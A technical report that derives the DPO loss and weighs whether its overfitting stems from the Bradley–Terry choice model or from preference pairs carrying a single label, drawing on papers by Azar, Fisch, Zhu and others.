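# Whether DPO overfits because of the Bradley–Terry model or because each pair is labelled once

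## How DPO learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about pairs of responses. The model produces two responses to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response that annotators pick. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function that fits in a few lines of code. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among recent models whose recipes include DPO, though he regards it as a way to get a good model, not the best one.

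When all the labels on a pair mark the same response as better, DPO's loss keeps falling however far the model raises that response's probability relative to the other's. Azar, Rowland and colleagues call this overfitting in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), and attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption about human choice behind DPO's loss. Another explanation is that the data causes it, because each pair usually has only one label. Deciding between the two explanations takes some notation and a short derivation.

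### One labelled pair

An annotator reads a prompt x, such as a request to summarize a forum post, and two responses, then chooses one. The chosen response is the preferred response, y_w, and the other is the rejected response, y_l. A preference dataset is a list of such triples (x, y_w, y_l). One that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label marking the one a person preferred.

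People disagree about such choices. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people judge the same summaries, two judges agreed 65 per cent of the time in one comparison and 87 per cent in another. Each pair therefore has a true preference probability, p*, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response to the second. If two random annotators agree on a pair 65 per cent of the time, p* for that pair is about 0.77 or 0.23. Azar and colleagues treat a label as a single draw, which is 1 with probability p* and 0 otherwise. The observed preference, p̂, is the share of collected labels that favour the first response, so with one label it can only be 0 or 1.

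A language model assigns each possible response a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers call this distribution a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers. The trained policy should stay near it, for two reasons: a learned reward is only accurate for responses like those the annotators compared, and unrestrained maximization can collapse the model's variety onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. In RLHF, then, the aim is to maximize

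E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for a response and β is the regularization strength, the weight on staying close to the reference policy.

### From the Bradley–Terry model to the loss

Rewards are not observable, but choices are. The Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, connects the two:

p*(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

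Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Any function F that turns a reward gap into a preference probability is called a link function, and the Bradley–Terry model uses F = σ.

The Bradley–Terry assumption restricts which preferences are possible once there are three responses. If the first beats the second 73 per cent of the time, and the second beats the third 73 per cent of the time, then the first must beat the third 88 per cent of the time, because the reward gaps add. Real annotators' preferences may not follow this rule. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that enlarging the model does not fix this, since no assignment of one score to each response can reproduce such preferences. With only two responses, any p* strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some finite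 reward gap.

The derivation of DPO starts from the RLHF objective. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimize, the average over π of

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β.

The two terms fold into one logarithm, that of π(y) divided by π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). This denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the rescaled denominator, minus a constant, log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

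π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In other words, take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), then renormalize. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Writing π for the policy in training, the difference is βh, where

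h = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)].

The quantity h is the log-ratio gap: how far training has moved the pair apart. The product βh is the reward gap, Δ, the difference in reward that DPO implicitly assigns to the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of the annotator's actual choice is σ(βh), and fitting the policy by maximum likelihood means minimizing the average over the dataset of

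−log σ(βh).

This is the DPO loss. Before training, π equals π_ref, so h is 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the odds of y_w against y_l, h becomes 0.693, but at β = 0.1 (the default in the original experiments) Δ is only 0.07. The implied preference probability rises to 0.517 and the loss falls to 0.659. When β is small, a moderate difference in reward requires a very large change in the policy.

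Each training step pushes log π(y_w) up and log π(y_l) down, with weight β·σ(−Δ). The weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the gap Δ grows, but it never reaches zero. The loss depends only on this gap, not on either probability alone. As Lambert points out, training can therefore reduce the loss while y_w becomes less probable, as long as the probability of y_l falls faster.

### The reward gap that minimizes the loss

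Now let several annotators label the same pair, and measure Δ as the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. A share p̂ of the labels favours the first, so the average loss on the pair is

L(Δ) = −p̂ · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p̂) · log σ(−Δ).

The slope of this curve is σ(Δ) − p̂. It is negative while the implied probability is below the observed one, positive afterwards, and zero exactly once, where σ(Δ) = p̂. Solving for the gap gives

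Δ = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)),

the log-odds of the observed preference. Wills and colleagues state the same result for the true preference probability, with the convention that the answer is plus or minus infinity when that probability is 1 or 0.

The calculation treats the pair as isolated, meaning that its responses appear in no other comparison and training can set its gap independently of all others. Real networks share parameters across pairs, so an update on one pair also changes the gaps of others. The formula therefore gives the value towards which a pair pulls its gap, which may not be the value the gap reaches.

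| Observed preference p̂ | Best reward gap Δ | Log-ratio gap h at β = 0.1 | Change in the odds of the first response against the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | about 58-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | about a million-fold |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | about 10²⁰-fold |
| 1 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

The factors in the last column apply to whole responses, so the change per token is much smaller. If both responses are 200 tokens long, a log-ratio gap of 46 amounts to making each token of one about 12 per cent more probable and each token of the other about 11 per cent less. The factors also depend a good deal on β. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the pair with p̂ = 0.8 needs a log-ratio gap of only 2.8, a 16-fold change in the odds.

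The bottom row, where p̂ = 1, is the one in dispute. The second term of L disappears, leaving a loss of log(1 + e^(−Δ)). This equals 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In this report, "divergence" on its own refers to this situation, not to the KL divergence. Since h is Δ/β, an infinite reward gap means an infinite log-ratio gap at any β. Azar and colleagues begin their argument that the KL penalty fails from this point. A training run stops after finitely many steps, so its gaps are finite. By a gap of 10, the slope is so close to zero that the pair contributes almost nothing to further updates.

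In practice, DPO minimizes the empirical loss, which is averaged over the collected labels. The population loss uses the true preference probability p* in place of p̂. For a pair with p* = 0.8, the population loss is smallest at a gap of 1.39. With one annotator, the empirical optimum is at plus infinity 80% of the time and at minus infinity 20% of the time. With many annotators, p̂ is close to 0.8, so the empirical optimum is close to 1.39. But if p* is exactly 1, the population loss has no finite optimum either, so collecting more labels would not make the empirical optimum finite.

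### Three things called overfitting

Divergence is the narrowest meaning of "overfitting". Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, where they write that DPO's implicit rewards "overfit, and trend towards infinite magnitude". Algebra can show whether a loss diverges on given labels, without training a model. A huge gap is not harmful in itself. If every annotator prefers the first response, a policy with a huge gap in that response's favour has at least ranked the pair correctly.

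In ordinary statistics, by contrast, a model overfits when it fits its training data well but predicts new data badly. For DPO, the new data are preferences the model was not trained on. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) defines the risk of preference learning by how often the model distinguishes preferred from rejected responses on future samples. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a similar measure, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, with half credit for ties. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a modest weakness of this kind in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, which compared DPO's implicit reward with a separately trained reward model. The two fitted the training data about equally well, but on five datasets unlike the training set, DPO's accuracy was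 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst.

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, so it can miss the effects of divergence altogether. If training pushes the gap to 10 in the right direction for the earlier pair with p* = 0.8, the policy agrees with 80 per cent of new annotators, which is the best any policy can do. However, its expected loss on a new label is about 2.0, compared with 0.5 at the best gap and 0.69 for the untrained model. Held-out loss is worse than before training because the policy is nearly certain of its prediction, and one new annotator in five disagrees with it.

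In over-optimization, the policy gets worse by true preference while the training loss keeps falling. The idea comes from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and measured how far they could optimize against the second before the score from the first fell. The DPO paper left open whether the same thing happens without a separate reward model, and raised the possibility that a slight late dip in its own dialogue results was an example.

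Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. As the policy moved away from the reference, the win rate (the share of comparisons won) first rose and then fell, and runs with a weak penalty tended to peak after a quarter of the data. For DPO, the loss and the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward were only weakly related to the win rate. GPT-4's verdict is a stand-in for true preference here, although in the original DPO experiments GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter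 model trained with DPO on the same summarization task reached a win rate of 52.3 per cent and finished at 49.2. That drop is small, and the DPO figure is reported without an error range.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, add that stopping training early based on held-out loss does not reliably prevent over-optimization, because this loss is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's responses. A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible responses, but the trained model can produce any of them.

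In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, there are three possible responses but only two labels, which contradict each other: one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, and another prefers y₂ to y₁. Because p̂ is 0.5, the best reward gap is zero and does not diverge. Yet if the reference policy gives equal probability to y₁ and y₂, a policy can reach the same low loss by splitting its probability evenly between them or by putting nearly all of it on y₃, a response that no annotator saw. If y₃ is bad, the policy that favours it is bad, but not because of an infinite reward gap or a misjudged preference between y₁ and y₂.

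The Bradley–Terry and single-label explanations of DPO's overfitting both primarily explain divergence. Experiments have to determine how much of the poor prediction and over-optimization they also explain.

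## The case against the Bradley–Terry model

Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute DPO's overfitting to the step in which the Bradley–Terry model turns judgements about pairs into a score for each response. To isolate the effect of this step, they wrote an objective that contains only preference probabilities and worked out which version of it reproduces DPO.

### An objective written in preferences

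For a fixed prompt, their objective is to maximize

E[Ψ(p*(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π in training and y′ from μ, the policy that produced the responses for annotators to compare. Ψ (psi) can be any function that turns a probability into a number and never decreases. Choosing Ψ therefore means deciding how much a given chance of winning is worth. The name for the whole family is ΨPO, short for Ψ-preference optimization.

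The solution has the same form as in RLHF. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(p*(y preferred to y′)) over responses y′ from μ. The best policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β),

so g plays the part of the reward, and the log-ratio gap between two responses is the difference in their g divided by β.

DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p* is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The log-odds function is the inverse of σ, so Ψ(p*) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. The Ψ objective therefore reduces to the RLHF objective, which has the same optimum as DPO.

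This equivalence requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold. When the model doesn't hold, the formula above no longer gives DPO's optimal policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the optimal policy then generally has no closed form, only a condition that it must satisfy.

Log-odds change fastest when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to Ψ, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67. This can change which response counts as best. Suppose one response beats its two rivals 99 and 40 per cent of the time, while another beats each of them 75 per cent of the time. The second has the higher average win rate, 75 per cent against 69.5, but the first has nearly twice the total log-odds, 4.2 against 2.2.

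Log-odds have no upper limit, which is a more serious problem than the stretching, because stretching alone would not overcome the KL penalty. The log-odds are about 4.6 at a probability of 0.99, about 13.8 at 0.999999, and infinite at 1.

### When one response always wins

If every annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂, then p* = 1 and the Bradley–Terry reward gap between them is infinite. The log-ratio gap is then also infinite at any β, so π(y₂)/π(y₁) = 0 in the optimal policy. The rejected response gets zero probability, however strong the KL penalty.

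The KL penalty is finite, so it cannot offset an infinite reward. If the reference policy gives each of the two responses a probability of 0.5, moving all the probability onto y₁ produces a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty is β times this, so it is 6.9 at β = 10 and 693 at β = 1,000.

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets Ψ(q) = q and so caps the value of winning at 1. In the same example, IPO gives y₁ a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. A stronger penalty therefore does keep the policy closer to the reference.

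"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also argues that DPO's regularization gets steadily weaker as preferences become more deterministic. This is correct, but the weakening is slow. With a uniform reference policy over y₁ and y₂, DPO's optimum sets the odds of y₁ against y₂ at (p*/(1 − p*)) to the power 1/β, where p* is the true probability that y₁ is preferred. At β = 10, a p* of 0.99 gives y₁ a probability of only 0.61, and a p* of 0.999999 gives it 0.80. For any p* below 1, a large enough β brings the policy arbitrarily close to the reference. The penalty fails completely only at p* = 1, and the human judges in the original DPO experiments disagreed on some pairs.

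An observed preference of 1 arises far more easily than a true preference of 1, because a few labels can all agree by chance. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair with p* = 0.8 and only a few labels, all of which favour the better response. With three labels, this happens 51 per cent of the time. The observed preference is then 1, and the policy that minimizes the empirical loss gives the other response zero probability at every β. They expect this to be a substantial problem for language models, where the number of possible prompts and responses is enormous.

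### Experiments with three responses

They tested the argument by training policies on problems with no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c.

The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, which a softmax function (exponentiate, then normalize) turned into probabilities. Adam, a standard optimizer, trained them for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Each step used nine labels drawn at random with replacement. The runs covered several values of β, with ten random seeds for each, and the results barely varied between seeds.

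The first dataset, D1, has one label for each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. DPO ended with all the probability on a at every β, but IPO did not become deterministic when β was large.

Both results follow from the losses. Each term in DPO's loss falls as its gap grows, and the three labels agree on an order, so widening all the gaps together always lowers the loss. Each term in IPO's loss is smallest when its gap is 1/(2β). The three gaps cannot all equal 1/(2β), because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. With a uniform reference policy, IPO's total loss is minimized when a has probability 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.1.

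The runs were also long enough for DPO to get close to its limit. Over 18,000 steps, the policy is trained on each of the three labels about 54,000 times, and Adam scales its steps to the recent size of the gradient, which helps the policy keep moving where the loss is nearly flat. In *BPO*, by comparison, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on preference pairs for two passes over the data. D1 shows where DPO's loss leads, but a language model may stop well short of it. D1 also can't separate the two explanations of divergence, because every pair has a single label and the loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

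Labelling each pair once can also produce a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Azar and colleagues list this dataset as D2 but concentrate on D1. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit D2, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, yet DPO does not diverge on it. The three score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, and the loss is lowest when each gap is zero, which keeps the policy equal to the reference policy. A mismatch between the Bradley–Terry model and the labels is therefore not enough to make the gap infinite.

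In the next experiment, one response never wins, and according to the paper, DPO drives its probability to zero at any β. The paper describes this as less disruptive than the D1 result but much more common in real data, where annotators may see a response only once. In a dataset of isolated pairs with one label each, every rejected response never wins.

The dataset Azar and colleagues print for this experiment, D3, does not match the result they describe. In both the November 2023 preprint and the published version, D3 contains two labels, a over b and b over a, and neither label includes c. In both versions, they report that DPO ignored the reference policy at every β, while IPO changed the probability of the unobserved response gradually as β changed.

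Neither loss could produce this from the printed labels. As in the earlier example, two labels contradict each other and no annotator saw the third response. Both losses are lowest when the gap between a and b is zero, whatever β is. The probability of c cancels out of that gap, so the number controlling c receives no gradient. The same point about IPO appears in an appendix to the paper: if the data cover only two of three responses, infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

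One more label, b over c, would remove the discrepancy. Then c would have lost once and never won, and the pair of a and c would remain unobserved, as the text requires. DPO's loss would keep falling as the probability of c shrank, while IPO would stop at a finite gap. The extra label is only a guess at what the authors ran, and according to the checklist in the published paper, they did not provide source code. The claim about responses that never win is sound if the response has lost at least once, but this follows from the algebra, and D3 as printed adds no evidence for it.

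*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* concludes that its small experiments, including one with four responses in the published version, are enough to prove that IPO is better suited than DPO to sampled preferences. That conclusion is too strong. The experiment on dataset D1 confirms that DPO diverges when the labels are consistent and every observed preference is 0 or 1. But it includes no held-out labels or language model, and the paper leaves tests on language models to future work.

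### What the argument blames

Azar and colleagues give different causes for overfitting in different parts of their paper. In the introduction, they blame the assumption that scores can replace pairwise preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, and say that it becomes a problem when true or sampled preferences are deterministic or nearly so. In their section on weak regularization, they add the shortage of data, which can make a true preference probability of 0.8 appear to be 1. When they introduce IPO, they attribute overfitting to the combination of an unbounded Ψ and the lack of a separately trained reward model in DPO. In the conclusion, they return to the Bradley–Terry model and present removing it as the way to avoid overfitting.

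IPO also replaces preferences with scores, so that replacement cannot be the whole problem. In IPO, the score g(y) is the average chance that y beats a response from μ, and according to the IPO paper, RLHF could use this number as its reward. The log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model are unbounded, but an average chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, so the log-ratio gap in IPO's ideal policy can never exceed 1/β.

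The argument also does not depend on annotators violating the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions. It uses two responses, and for two responses the model can represent any preference probability except 0 or 1. The paper's appendix also proves that DPO and RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model reach the same policy even when annotators do not follow that model, provided that some set of finite rewards minimizes the loss. This condition is meant to exclude infinite rewards, which are the case in dispute.

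RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model too, so if that model were enough to cause overfitting in practice, RLHF should overfit as much as DPO. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" says that both methods are vulnerable in principle, but suggests that RLHF is more robust because a trained reward model tends to underfit and keep its rewards finite.

The 0.8 example further complicates the case, because the true preference has a finite Bradley–Terry reward gap. The gap becomes infinite only when a small sample gives an estimated preference of 1 instead of 0.8. The argument establishes that the logistic link function has no finite reward gap for a preference of 1, but not that DPO overfits because people's preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

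### How later papers shortened the claim

Many later papers blame the Bradley–Terry model without stating the original conditions. For example, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) states that assuming the model "causes over-optimization issues in DPO", but omits the preference of 1 and the small sample. It also describes a different effect from D1 if "over-optimization" has its usual meaning of a decline in quality. D1 shows a policy moving as far as possible from its reference towards the response that won every comparison.

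*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) lists overfitting as a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model itself, citing Azar and colleagues. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), describes IPO as a way to bypass the Bradley–Terry assumption and cites the synthetic experiments to show that DPO can overfit. A reader of either paper could reasonably expect overfitting to be a risk for every method that uses the Bradley–Terry model and for no others.

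*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's overfitting to its implicit reward, which has no bound and can therefore outweigh the KL term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it to the fact that DPO can approach zero loss by making the gap between the preferred and rejected responses infinitely large, and does not mention Bradley–Terry as the cause. The guide adds that DPO pushes the probability of the preferred response to 1, but this does not follow, because the loss depends only on the gap. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) says that DPO can overfit the preference dataset but gives no cause.

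Azar and colleagues use "deterministic" to describe a preference probability of 0 or 1, but Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, later used it to mean that the same preferences recur during training. Their data fit the original meaning quite well, because each pair consists of a machine translation and a professional's corrected version, which they treat as better by construction. They chose IPO's loss for that reason. More annotators might well prefer the corrected version too, and DPO's loss would then still have no finite optimum.

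*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) preserves more of the original argument than most papers do. Its appendix first describes how someone might wrongly infer from the observed labels that one response is always preferred. It then applies the Bradley–Terry model, which turns that inference into an infinite reward gap. In this account, the mistake about people's preferences comes from the data, before the Bradley–Terry model is applied.

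## The case against one label per pair

The other explanation attributes divergence to the number of people who judge each pair, not to the choice model. If only one person judges a pair, the observed preference is 0 or 1 even when annotators in general disagree, and DPO then fits that preference as if they all agreed.

### How often labels agree by chance

Take a pair with p* = 0.8 and let k annotators label it independently. They all choose the first response with probability 0.8^k and all choose the second with probability 0.2^k. In general, the chance of an observed preference of 0 or 1 is

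p*^k + (1 − p*)^k.

| Labels on the pair | Chance that all agree | Chance that all agree on the less popular response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0000001 |

A pair's best gap is infinite when all its labels agree, and with one label they always do, whatever p* is. Adding labels reduces wrong answers much faster than it reduces divergence. With five labels at p* = 0.8, the best gap is infinite in the wrong direction for about one pair in 3,000, but in the right direction for almost one in three. Extra labels help least where people nearly agree. At p* = 0.95, ten labels are unanimous 60 per cent of the time, and at p* = 1 they always are.

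*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) sums this expression over all compared pairs to bound the chance that any of them has wins in only one direction. By the same sum, ten labels each would still leave about 1,070 unanimous pairs among 10,000 isolated pairs with p* = 0.8. It would take 55 labels each to bring the chance of even one below 5 per cent.

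With k = 2, the formula gives the rate at which two annotators agree. The agreement rates in the original DPO experiments were 65 and 87 per cent, so with two labels per pair, about 65 to 87 per cent of the pairs would still have an observed preference of 0 or 1.

The agreement rates also limit how many true preferences can be deterministic. Two random annotators agree at least half the time on any pair, so if a share s of the pairs has p* equal to 0 or 1, overall agreement is at least s + (1 − s)/2. This means s is at most 30 per cent if the agreement rate is 65 per cent, and at most 74 per cent if it is 87 per cent.

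Some papers don't clearly distinguish true preferences from observed ones. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, model each label as a random draw with probability p*, yet write that preferences are deterministic "in most cases". That is true of observed preferences when each pair has one label, but it can't be true of the annotators' actual preferences in the comparison where judges agreed 65 per cent of the time.

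### The likelihood of one label

Suppose the only annotator chose the first response. A choice model with link function F gives this label the probability F(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap in favour of the first response. Maximum likelihood estimation maximises F(Δ) over Δ. If F rises over the whole range of gaps, no finite gap maximises it, because a larger gap always makes the label more probable. This is true of every such link, including the logistic function, so a finite gap can maximise the likelihood only if the link stops rising at some finite gap.

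The probit model is the usual alternative to Bradley–Terry. It assumes that annotators perceive the difference in quality with normally distributed error, so F is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two models give these losses for one label:

| Reward gap Δ | Logistic loss, −log σ(Δ) | Probit loss, −log Φ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.173 |
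| 2 | 0.127 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 |

The gaps are in different units, since a gap of 1 means a preference probability of 0.73 in the logistic model and 0.84 in the probit model. But both columns fall towards zero without reaching it, so replacing the Bradley–Terry model with the probit model would not remove the divergence.

More labels change the result in both models. For any such link function, as for the logistic one, the best gap is the Δ at which F(Δ) equals the share of labels favouring the first response. When that share is eight in ten, the best gap is 1.39 in the logistic model and 0.84 in the probit model. At nine in ten, the gaps are 2.20 and 1.28, and at ten in ten both are infinite. One dissenting annotator therefore makes the best gap finite. Adding a second, contradictory label to a pair that has only one moves the best gap from infinity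 to zero.

The argument depends on maximum likelihood. IPO's squared loss is minimized at a finite gap when a pair has a single label. One label per pair therefore causes divergence only when the loss keeps falling as the implied probability approaches 1.

### Whole datasets of single labels

Fisch and colleagues extend the argument from one pair to a dataset. They attribute the infinite rewards to datasets with one or at most a few annotations per pair, although they also repeat Azar and colleagues' argument about a true preference of 1. In their proof, they omit the prompt and assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response.

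Under these assumptions, DPO's loss is a sum of terms −log σ(Δᵢ), one for each pair, and training can set each gap Δᵢ without affecting the others. Each term is positive at any finite gap and approaches zero as the gap grows, so the total can approach zero only if every gap goes to infinity. This is their Proposition 1, and it holds for every β above zero.

β changes how far the policy has moved by the time the loss is nearly flat. A loss of 0.01 on a pair corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6. Reaching that gap means multiplying the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by about 10²⁰ at β = 0.1, but by only 1.6 at β = 10. A run that stops at this loss can therefore stay close to the reference policy if β is large, although moving further away would still lower the loss.

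According to their Corollary 1, a policy is optimal exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a positive probability, however small. This assumes that the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose one annotator preferred a to b, another preferred c to d, and nobody saw a fifth response, e. One optimal policy produces a and c 50 per cent of the time each. Another produces a and c 0.1 per cent of the time each and e the remaining 99.8 per cent. Both policies give b and d zero probability, so both have zero DPO loss. A policy with finite parameters can only approach these optima.

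Single labels explain only part of this result. They drive the probabilities of b and d to zero, but the policy can favour e because the loss depends only on the gap within each pair, a weakness that Jiang and colleagues also find in IPO. Suppose ten annotators judged each pair and eight preferred a to b and c to d. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the loss would be lowest when the odds within each pair were 4 to 1. A policy could meet this target by giving a and c probabilities of 0.0008 each, b and d 0.0002 each, and e 0.998. More labels would make the reward gaps finite but still let the policy produce a response that no annotator saw.

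Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because datasets have few annotations per pair and models have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs. The first assumption, that comparisons do not overlap, is easy to meet, since any dataset with one pair for each prompt satisfies it. The second, that each response has its own parameters, is harder to accept, because a language model uses the same weights for every response and having more weights does not by itself change this.

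### One rare comparison among many

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) studies RLHF's separate reward model, which developers usually train with the same logistic loss on reward gaps. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao simplify the problem to a few options, or "arms", each with its own reward parameter. In their example, the true rewards are 1 for the first arm and 0 for the second and third, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the first arm beats either of the others 73 per cent of the time.

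Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first and second arms but only one of the first and third. The estimated gap between the first two will be close to its true value of 1. The estimated gap between the first and third will be plus infinity with probability 0.73 and minus infinity with probability 0.27. If it is minus infinity, a policy trained on these rewards will always choose the third arm, whose true reward is 0.

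Theorem 2.2 in the paper shows that a larger dataset need not help. For any number of comparisons n above 500, let each comparison involve the first and third arms with probability 1/n, and otherwise the first and second. The expected number of comparisons between the first and third arms is then always one. The proof has three steps:

1. Exactly one such comparison occurs with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36.
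2. The third arm wins it with probability above 0.26.
3. With probability at least 0.09, both happen, and the estimated reward of the third arm is infinite. The population loss then exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any chosen amount.

The figure of 0.09 is conservative. An infinite gap in the right direction also makes the population loss infinite, because 27 per cent of annotators would still choose the third arm. For large n, the gap between the first and third arms is infinite in either direction in about 51 per cent of datasets. In another 37 per cent, the two arms are never compared and the data do not determine the gap. The gap is finite in the remaining 12 per cent.

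The paper also includes the standard consistency result that the estimated rewards converge to the true ones if the dataset grows while the proportions of the different comparisons stay fixed. Every compared pair then gets more and more labels, whereas in Theorem 2.2 the rarest pair still has about one. A preference dataset that grows by adding new pairs, each labelled once, remains in the situation of Theorem 2.2 however large it becomes.

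This example is strong evidence against one version of the Bradley–Terry explanation. The annotators' choices fit the model perfectly and all the true reward gaps are finite, so a mismatch between the model and human preferences can't be the cause. The example doesn't rule out the logistic loss as a cause. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to using that loss on data in which some comparisons are rare, and they conclude that the underlying source is the variance of the labels, though they allow that bias may contribute.

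They tested the idea in a simulation with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms. Maximum likelihood overfit, but they ran only one random seed. They also trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on dialogue pairs that a larger reward model had labelled through the Bradley–Terry formula. The models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. This experiment shows that overfitting can occur when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, but it does not show that single labels caused it, because the number of labels per pair did not vary.

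### Pairs that share responses

When several comparisons involve the same response, a single label no longer determines the gap between two scores by itself. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 with the condition for the Bradley–Terry model to have finite scores in this case, and notes that linking all the items through comparisons is not enough to guarantee this.

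Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state Ford's condition in terms of sport. Finite scores exist if and only if, however the teams are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent version. If an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser, it must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. The scores are then also unique, up to a constant added to all of them.

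To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group won every comparison with the other. Adding the same amount to all the scores in the winning group leaves the gaps inside each group unchanged and widens every gap between the groups. The loss falls each time, so it has no finite minimum. (If the groups never met, the loss does not change at all, and the data say nothing about how far apart they are.)

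The condition is also sufficient. If every split has wins in both directions and the scores spread apart without limit, the gap between some two neighbouring scores must also grow without limit. This gap splits the items into a high group and a low group. At least one item in the low group beat one in the high group, so the loss on that label goes to infinity. The minimum must therefore lie at finite scores.

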